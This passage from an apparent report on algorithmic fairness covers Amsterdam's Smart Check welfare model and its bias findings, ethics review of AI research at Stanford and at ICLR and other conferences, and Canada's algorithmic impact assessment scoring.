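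*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a "fairness shield", a program that monitors a system in use and overrides some of its decisions to keep a chosen fairness metric within limits over a fixed period. The shield is designed to interfere as little as possible. It uses each person's protected characteristic, so it raises the same legal problem as group thresholds.

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined which methods developers use in public software projects. Overall, developers corrected the data most often and the outputs least often, while corrections during training became more popular over time. Developers generally checked a correction by recalculating the bias metrics.

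### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer may not need to correct a model if an equally accurate one already treats the groups more equally. US law gives companies a reason to look for such a model, because even if a company justifies a practice that has a disparate impact, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the alternative must serve the same goal with less disparate impact, and the company must have been able to find it without undue hardship.

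Model multiplicity makes alternatives with smaller disparities likely. Laufer and colleagues randomly generated alternatives to existing models and found that some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes without being less useful to the company. They proved that finding the best possible alternative can take an impractical amount of computation, but they argue that this seldom prevents a company from finding one better than its current model.

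It is harder to prove that an alternative model is really better. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone in the company's old data who turned out to be a good borrower, and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, yet no bank could use it. A court therefore cannot tell from existing records alone whether a model is a genuine alternative, and also has to judge whether it would work on future applicants. A milder problem arises when a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap. That gap will be small partly by luck, so the developer needs to check it on fresh records.

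Companies also need to know when they may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for developers who retrain a model repeatedly from different random starting numbers. After each round, the rule gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. A company could show a court that this limit was small. However, the limit covers only this kind of retraining. The large improvement in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer studied came from changing the target, which retraining on costs would not have found.

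### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

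The model used 15 input variables, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that shows how each variable affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement employee, who checked whether they deserved an investigation. A second employee would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

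The city trained its model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled each one "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that they did so subjectively. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training records were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's manual for developers, tells them to first ask which groups a system could harm and how, and then choose a metric that fits the harm. For Smart Check, the city chose the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. An unjustified investigation can be distressing, and the city wanted to spread this burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable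 groups.

### The clients' council and the outside advisers

In late 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council's questions led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

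The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, did not. He warned that equalising results by migration background might leave the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

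The Participation Council could advise but not veto, and the city kept developing the model after receiving its advice. The city council abolished the body in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly (Amsterdam City Council, 2024). On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the participants' role as crucial. They did change the model's inputs, but the city overruled them on the question they considered most important, which was whether to build the model at all.

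### The first model and its correction

The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
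| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the four measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth, the false discovery rate, was worse for Dutch applicants. Someone who looked only at that measure would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants. By the city's own measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

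The table also shows a weakness in the city's metric. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not deserve investigation. Based on the figures above, that proportion was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 percent, to match the Dutch figure, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. Innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to be investigated than innocent Dutch ones.

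The city took the unusual step of running the same test on its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, roughly the reverse of the model's pattern.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the rest. It did not try to correct other differences. In testing, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and so did those of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city concluded that the model was ready for a pilot.

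### The pilot

In the live pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April to July or April to August. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It increased the number of investigations rather than reducing it, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

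The city, by contrast, reports on its research site that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because both accounts rely on the city's data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. While running the tests, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

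"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. That would be 120 men and 146 women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The pilot was too small to prove that the model was biased against women, but it also gave the city no grounds for calling the model fair.

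In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council agreed with the alderman the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

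Stopping Smart Check left the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told reporters that many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. This is a stronger argument for testing and correcting the caseworkers' decisions than for keeping a model that did not clearly outperform them.

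### Why the gaps reversed

The model probably flagged too many people because its training data did not match real applications. Suppose half of the training records deserved investigation, compared with 7 percent of real applications. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data, but the odds among real applications are about 13 times lower, which is a probability of only 9 percent. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to deserve investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. These figures are rough, because 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged and not necessarily the share that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

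The same mismatch does not readily explain why the bias changed direction. Suppose the corrected model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of each nationality group in testing. Given the makeup of the test data, its false positive rates would have been about 26 percent for Dutch applicants and 35 percent for non-Dutch ones. If those rates had held in the pilot and 93 percent of applicants in each group were innocent, the model would have wrongly flagged about 25 percent of all Dutch applicants and 32 percent of all non-Dutch ones. It would have appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it appeared biased against Dutch ones.

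Overcorrection is another possible explanation. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, reweighing turned a gap of 0.3 points into a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. If the original bias against non-Dutch applicants was smaller among people who applied in 2023, a correction that fitted the earlier data would have gone too far. But overcorrection cannot explain the reversal for sex, which the city did not correct for. The bias against men remained after the reweighting, yet in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag women.

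Subjective labels could have affected both results. Employees judged whether each flag was wrong, so the measured bias could change if different people made the judgments, or if they were more or less strict, even if the model gave the same scores. The pilot's pattern also resembled the caseworkers' own, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals. Staff may have judged these groups' applications differently, but the resemblance could be a coincidence.

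The applicants may also have changed, since the earlier test covered part of the pandemic and the pilot took place more than a year after it ended. A changed population, inconsistent labels and chance could each have reversed both gaps, and the published totals are not detailed enough to separate their effects. A low threshold may have contributed too, because gaps between groups vary with the threshold, but there is no evidence that raising it would have removed the bias.

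### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

The impossibility theorem rules out only exact equality, so all the gaps can shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". But that is roughly what happened in Amsterdam, where the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates and substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates.

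Ionescu and colleagues found that, in the simulation with a higher-risk minority, reweighing reduced the difference in the share of people flagged from 4.1 to 2.1 points and also reduced the difference in false negative rates. A more accurate model can narrow both of these gaps and the gap in false positive rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 500 cases worth investigating in A and 300 in B. The old model correctly flags 350 people in A and 180 in B, and wrongly flags 150 in A and 45 in B. The new model correctly flags 400 in A and 240 in B, and wrongly flags 50 in A and 35 in B.

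| Gap between A and B, percentage points | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| False positive rate | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| False negative rate | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| False discovery rate | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 10.5 | 1.5 |

Every gap shrinks, although the base rates are still 50 and 30 percent. Developers cannot always find such a model, but when metrics conflict, they have reason to look for better inputs and labels before deciding which group should lose.

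Correcting bias on one characteristic can also affect bias on another. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened this gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs also unavoidable, but no theorem implies that a correction for nationality must harm parents. The city did not notice the wider gap because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. This is a simpler example of what de Zwart had warned about.

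### Whether corrections last

Corrections can fail after deployment, even if the model stays the same, because the people it scores change. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out which fairness metrics still hold when only the base rates change. Suppose a system flags 80 percent of people for whom the outcome is true and 20 percent of everyone else, in both groups. If the base rate is 30 percent in each group, the system flags 38 percent of each. If the base rate in one group later rises to 50 percent, the system flags 50 percent of that group and still 38 percent of the other. Demographic parity and equal predictive value no longer hold, since the groups are flagged at different rates and flags are correct 80 percent of the time in the changed group but 63 percent in the other. Equalised odds still holds because the error rates have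 not changed in either group.

They prove that, apart from special cases, no useful system with fixed thresholds can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change. They also propose a method that estimates the new base rates from unlabelled data and adjusts each group's threshold, which restored demographic parity in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The method assumes that the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same for people in the same group with the same outcome, which may not have been true in Amsterdam. Its group thresholds also raise the legal problem described above.

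Real data from Bristol suggest that changes over time weaken corrections. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, trained models to predict crime rates in the city's wards and measured whether the predictions were less accurate in wards with more residents of a particular race or religion. They tried four corrections, including reweighting and copying records from the smaller group. When they mixed all years and tested on a random fifth of the records, the accuracy gap shrank by more than 25 percent in six results. When they trained on 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, as a city would have to do, it shrank that much in only three.

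For example, one neural network's predictions were less accurate in wards with many Chinese residents. On the random test, copying records reduced the gap in average error from 13.5 to 9.4 crimes per 1,000 people. On the 2022 test, the same correction slightly widened the gap, from 13.2 to 13.8, and adding random noise to the copied records raised it to 24.4. The study covers only one city and no system in use, but it shows that a random test can make a correction look more durable than it is.

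*Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that little research has examined how deployed public-sector systems behave. Such evidence is scarce partly because equalised odds, the metric most likely to still hold when base rates change, is hard to monitor. A city can check demographic parity every week by counting how many people the model flags in each group, but to check equalised odds it must also investigate a random sample of the people the model did not flag.

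## Ethics review of AI research

Amsterdam's developers measured the bias in their first model only after they had collected labels and trained it. Someone who reads a plan before the work begins can question a dataset or a target while it is still easy to change. Universities already have committees that review research plans, but these committees exist to protect study participants, and the people an AI system discriminates against are usually not participants.

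### What a research ethics board does

A *research ethics board*, called an institutional review board in the US, decides whether a planned study treats its participants acceptably. These boards grew out of medical scandals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) recounts one in which US health officials studied 399 Black men with untreated syphilis over 40 years, deceived them about the experiment, and withheld the cure after doctors found one.

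The American rules for federally supported research, known as the *Common Rule*, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A review board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. Members check that the risks to participants are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, and that the researchers will obtain consent, protect privacy and select participants fairly.

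The requirement to select participants fairly comes closest to a rule about biased data, but it is mainly meant to protect people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners, children and the poor. A study could meet it and still include too few pregnant patients to train a reliable model.

### How AI research escapes the boards

Under the Common Rule, ethics boards review research on *human subjects*, meaning living people whom a researcher interacts with or intervenes on to get information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A team that receives hospital records without names, and cannot readily work out whose they are, has no human subjects. Even a team that starts with identifiable records is exempt if it records the information in a form that does not identify patients and never contacts or re-identifies them.

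The Common Rule exempts research that uses publicly available information, even when the information identifies people. For example, the Flickr-Faces-HQ dataset contains 70,000 pictures of faces from a photo-sharing website, and a researcher could train a model on it without a full review. The rule defines research as work meant to produce general knowledge, so it would not cover a city that builds a fraud model purely for its own use. It separately exempts federal agencies' studies of benefit programmes.

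These exemptions also help people who look for discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru used public portraits of members of parliament to test commercial face programs, and requiring each politician's consent would have made the test much harder. But the exemptions depend on the risk to people in the data, not on what the finished model might do to others.

Even boards that do review an AI project "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh its risks. Suppose a team wants to interview patients and use their answers to train a model that allocates extra care. The board can ask whether the interviews are distressing and whether the answers are stored securely. If the model later denies care to sick Black patients, the board is not supposed to count that harm, because it comes from applying the results. This clause was still in force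 in June 2026.

Almost any discovery might eventually have bad effects, and this restriction is meant to keep a board from blocking useful research by speculating about them. Writing in *Science* in 2024, Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues give this as the clause's stated purpose. They suggest that the clause may also stop a board from using large benefits to society to excuse harm to participants.

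Rothstein and colleagues compared the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries. Eight require ethics boards to consider a study's implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. They add that in most countries, nobody knows how often boards do this or whether it changes the research. The UK is among the eight, yet the Ada Lovelace Institute found that British university committees usually don't assess how others might use AI research. Repealing the American prohibition would let boards ask about discrimination, but they would still need the time and knowledge to do it.

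### Six problems and the reforms so far

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to find out what goes wrong when committees review AI research. They read earlier studies, held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. They identified six problems:

- Many committees lack money, training and technical expertise, and their members are often unpaid volunteers.
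- Traditional ethics principles assume that researchers deal directly with their subjects, whereas an AI researcher may never know whose data a program has collected from the web.
- Principles for AI research are still developing, and committees apply them inconsistently. Most existing AI principles concern finished systems.
- Projects that involve several institutions or a company may go through several committees with different standards.
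- Committees typically review a project once, before it starts, but bias and misuse may become apparent only later.
- Company committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret, and bind outside experts to secrecy too.

The workshops are good evidence of what committee members find difficult, but they don't show how often committees approve discriminatory projects, because nobody followed a sample of approved projects to see what happened. In some well-known failures, institutional reviewers approved image recognition research that claimed to identify gay people and criminals from pictures.

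The three organisations recommended that researchers submit statements about effects on society, that committees include people whom the research may affect, and that high-risk projects go through several reviews. They also wanted funders to pay for reviewers' time. The Turing Institute already reviews its own projects at several stages.

Reform since then has come mainly through funding. UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* reports that Britain's arts and humanities research council built the recommendations into its Responsible AI programme. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked in 2024 for advice on adding ethical and social considerations to its review of grant proposals. The Common Rule, however, may be loosened. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that the US health department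 was working in September on a proposal to reduce the burden of the rules. The plans it describes concern consent and pressure on vulnerable participants, not long-range effects.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created a separate review in 2020 for the harms that its institutional review board does not cover. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review worked in its first year with a university programme that funds AI research.

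Applicants attach a statement, one to several pages long, to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then propose principles for reducing these risks and explain how their own design follows them. In the instructions' example, a healthcare algorithm might be biased against Black people, so the applicants could propose that developers audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups and say how they will collect the data for their own audit. Stanford added the section on remedies because early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

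The funding programme first chooses the proposals it wants to support, based on scientific merit, and sends them to a panel of Stanford academics from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from a different discipline. They comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond. Applicants and panellists may exchange several rounds of comments before the panel makes its recommendation, and the programme releases no money until they finish. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

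One large proposal was for AI tutors that would keep students learning over the long term. The panel asked whose data the team would use and how it would recruit a varied group of students. It also noticed, before there was any model to test, that the system's goal could lead to discrimination. A system rewarded for keeping students might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. In reply, the researchers put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of data collection and promised to test the system on different groups. They also agreed to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project, and the panel approved the proposal.

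In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Among the small projects, 18 teams had raised the risk that their data or participants would not be representative, but only seven had mentioned harm to particular groups. Panellists raised such harm in 11 projects where the researchers had not. They identified a new risk in 26 of the 35 small projects.

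### What the Stanford researchers said

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers with small grants. All who replied were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. Based on the published chart, that appears to be 15 of 26 people, and five of those 15 only "somewhat" agreed. With so few replies, the margin of error puts the share anywhere from 37 to 77 percent, according to the journal version, *Ethics and Society Review* (2021).

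Interviews with 16 of the researchers gave more mixed results. Four named a specific change they had made, and one of them also considered rebuilding the project around privacy. Six had barely started their projects and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have helped if the team had not already collected the data in question.

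The survey cannot establish how much the review changed, because nobody recorded the researchers' plans and attitudes beforehand or compared the researchers with similar applicants who had no review. A few people applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Researchers may also be reluctant to criticise a process that controls their next grant. The survey also left out the six large projects, which all had to respond to the panel, so it may have missed some of the largest effects. A better test would compare the original proposals with the finished research and check whether teams that promised to measure results by group had done so.

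Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding. Bias came up as a risk in 80 percent of the institute's projects, and worsening inequality in 60 percent. These figures measure how often researchers or panellists thought of a risk, not how many of the resulting systems were biased. For example, a team planning a tool to diagnose certain cancers discussed known racial and economic differences in treatment, and the panel worried that a model might learn them.

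The European Union has also tied ethics review to research money. In its Horizon 2020 programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist about their own proposals, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Staff or outside experts then checked the proposals that were in line for funding.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can reject a paper regardless of its data or funding. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, required authors to include a statement about their work's broader impact. It has since replaced the statement with a compulsory checklist that covers broader impact more briefly. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) criticises the checklist as long, tedious and invisible to readers.

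At the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a music technology conference, authors could add a page on ethics that didn't count toward the word limit, but only 37 of 133 papers included one. Six of the 37 reported only that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others did not discuss any harm. Seven papers mentioned bias in general terms. At NIME, a conference on musical instruments and interfaces, the statement was compulsory and 49 of 50 AI papers had one, but many authors wrote a single paragraph that closely followed the instructions. Requiring ethics statements makes authors more likely to write them, but it doesn't make them think harder about who might be harmed.

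Conferences also involve reviewers in ethics review. NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. At ICLR, another leading conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. The ICLR 2023 organisers reported screening 190 flagged papers.

### What happened to flagged papers

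*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an ethics flag changes the research. It studies submissions to ICLR because the conference publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, read the likely matches, and confirmed 446. For each confirmed match, they compared the part the reviewer had objected to with the same part of the later version.

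| Change related to the reviewer's concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluation | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83 percent of cases, the researchers had not changed the methods or procedures at issue. In the other 17 percent, they made changes such as removing details that identified people, adding a safety test or getting approval from an ethics board.

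Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, nine of which involved concerns about fairness and discrimination. Some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version of the paper. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised an ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others, so the ethical concern was probably not why the paper was rejected.

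The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another called the process editorial, although their team had cut the part reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data. The third, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, compared review to a coin flip. Three interviews are too few to represent the field, but the accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

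The study's main limitation is that it could not identify projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. The researchers did not confirm a later version for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If a tenth of these teams had given up for ethical reasons, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 that changed their methods or procedures. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to get published.

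Other uncertainties make the flags look more effective than they were. The comparison counts a test added after a flag as a change, even if the team added it for its own reasons or because a new co-author suggested it. But a flag can also be mistaken. Six of the 25 histories involved practices that existed before the review, and authors who have already dealt with a problem have nothing to change. The 83 percent is therefore strong evidence that most authors who resubmit change little, but it is not the failure rate of ethics review. It also covers every kind of ethical concern, so the rate for discrimination alone could differ.

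### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers depend heavily on what applicants tell them. One engineer in the Stanford interviews found it hard to look for flaws in their own project and wanted to be asked specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. Most applicants would sincerely answer no. To check that answer, a reviewer needs to know who is in the data, what the target variable represents and how the team will measure results for each group.

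A team might propose using insurance claims to select patients for extra care, as the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer studied did. A table of patients by race, sex and age would show whether any group has few patients in the data. The reviewer also needs to know how patients came to be in the data, because claims contain little about those who could not get to a doctor.

If a team proposes a model to predict "need" without saying how they will measure it, the reviewer should ask which column in the data they will use. If that column is next year's medical costs, the reviewer could then ask whether equally ill patients cost the same in every group. The team could check this before training the model, but counting patients by race would not reveal the problem.

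A proposal has no results yet, but it can include a plan for measuring them. The plan should name the groups to compare, the errors that matter and the outcome that counts as correct. The choice of outcome is easy to overlook, but a test by race that treated cost as the correct outcome would have missed the bias in the algorithm Obermeyer studied.

The plan also needs to include enough people from each group. Suppose the team sets aside 1,000 patients for testing, 50 of them from a minority, and 15 of those 50 become seriously ill. If the model misses three of the 15, its measured false negative rate for the minority is 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 48 percent. Even if the team reported results by group, it would learn little about how well the model works for the minority. A reviewer who sees the planned numbers before testing starts can ask for a larger test.

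Some of these questions require knowledge that academics may not have. Patients may know why people in their neighbourhood avoid the hospital. Similarly, welfare recipients in Amsterdam questioned variables that the city's developers had accepted. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that Stanford's process did not yet include members of affected communities, and that a panel like theirs could approve a healthcare algorithm that later turned out to be racially biased.

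### When to review

Ethics review is easier to act on when it comes early. Before a project starts, replacing cost with a measure of health may take an afternoon's discussion and a request for different records. Once the team has trained its models and written the paper, the same change could mean repeating most of the work, whereas adding a paragraph about limitations takes an hour. This difference in effort probably explains part of what Nishi and colleagues found, and the Stanford researcher who had already collected the data ran into the same problem.

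Stanford's 58 percent and ICLR's 17 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that early review works three times as well. The Stanford figure comes from what researchers said about their own projects, while the ICLR figure comes from what outsiders could see in later papers. The 4 in 16 Stanford interviewees who named a specific change are a closer comparison, though the sample is very small. Stanford also withheld funding until researchers responded, whereas ICLR's reviewers lost their influence once they had rejected a paper, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of reviewing early from the effect of being able to withhold funding.

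Review before a study starts also misses problems that appear only in the results. A team may plan a representative dataset and then fail to recruit enough people from one group. Under the Common Rule, boards generally need not keep reviewing a study once only data analysis remains, although that is when a team trains its model and could first discover a gap between groups. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou et al., 2019) argues for reviewing studies afterwards as well, partly because some researchers treat advance approval as a box to tick. Stanford has begun working with its funding programme to ask researchers for updates in their annual reports.

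Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences ask for an ethics submission before the full paper, and that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether they had dealt with the concern, without telling the other reviewers about the rejection. Disclosure would take fairly little effort and would directly address the loss of influence, if authors were honest and other conferences took part.

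Reviewing every project early would take much more work. Stanford's panel handled about 160 proposals in its first five years, while reviewers flagged 1,100 papers at ICLR in 2026 alone. Bernstein and colleagues think that staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which would cut the number professors read by about half.

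## Assessments of AI systems before they are used

*Impact assessments* can cover what American research boards leave out, including models that a city builds for its own use and the harm that finished models might do. Before launch, the organisation that plans to use a system describes in writing how the system is likely to affect people and how the organisation will address the risks. That organisation usually wants the system to go ahead, so how well an assessment works depends heavily on which questions the organisation has to answer and whether anyone else can stop the project.

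### One assessment from start to finish

Since 2019, Canada has required its federal agencies to assess automated decision systems. Its employment, transport and veterans' agencies and its federal police have done so, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Agencies fill in an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them.

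Suppose a department wants a model to flag benefit claims that probably contain mistakes so that staff can check them before paying. On the assessment form, the department first explains why it wants to automate and how well it expects the system to perform. It could answer "reduce overpayments" or "pay everyone the right amount", but these goals lead to different targets because the first leaves out people who receive too little.

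The next questions on the form are about the people affected, including people with disabilities and other groups who have faced unequal treatment. The department should involve its diversity specialists in answering them. The specialists might point out that disabled claimants often stop and restart work, so their incomes look irregular.

The 16 questions about data carry up to 55 of the 169 risk points, more than any other part. They cover the use of personal information and the steps taken to reduce bias. In this example the department has records of 50,000 past checks, but staff chose most of the claims they checked because something looked odd. A careful team would recognise these as selective labels and also check a random sample of claims.

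Neither the form's published description nor the directive behind it prescribes a fairness metric. Since a needless check delays a payment that is due, the department might choose the false positive rate. It tests the model on 4,000 randomly chosen claims:

| | Correct claims | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled claimants | 360 | 54 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 3,240 | 259 | 8% |

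A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the model treats every change in income as suspicious, developers could give it the reason for the change and test it again. The department could also promise to finish every check within a week, which would make each mistake less harmful but wouldn't narrow the gap.

Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system they built. The rules require them to publish only the second version, so the public may not be able to compare the two and see what changed.

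### How Canada scores the answers

The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points available for mitigation, it may deduct 15 percent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels. The table gives the main requirements at each level in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

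| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a description of the system and its training data | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A person | A person |
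| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, it must also develop a way to test the data and model for unintended bias before launch, and it must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

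Suppose the benefits model has 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd takes it past the 80 percent mark for mitigation, which lowers its risk score to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and moves it to Level II. A single point for a safeguard would therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision. The deduction also makes Level IV hard to reach, since a system with good mitigation answers needs nearly 90 percent of the possible risk points to get there.

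Departments that do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard then adds no points. It is odd for questions about risks, because a department that has never looked for a problem can get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found it.

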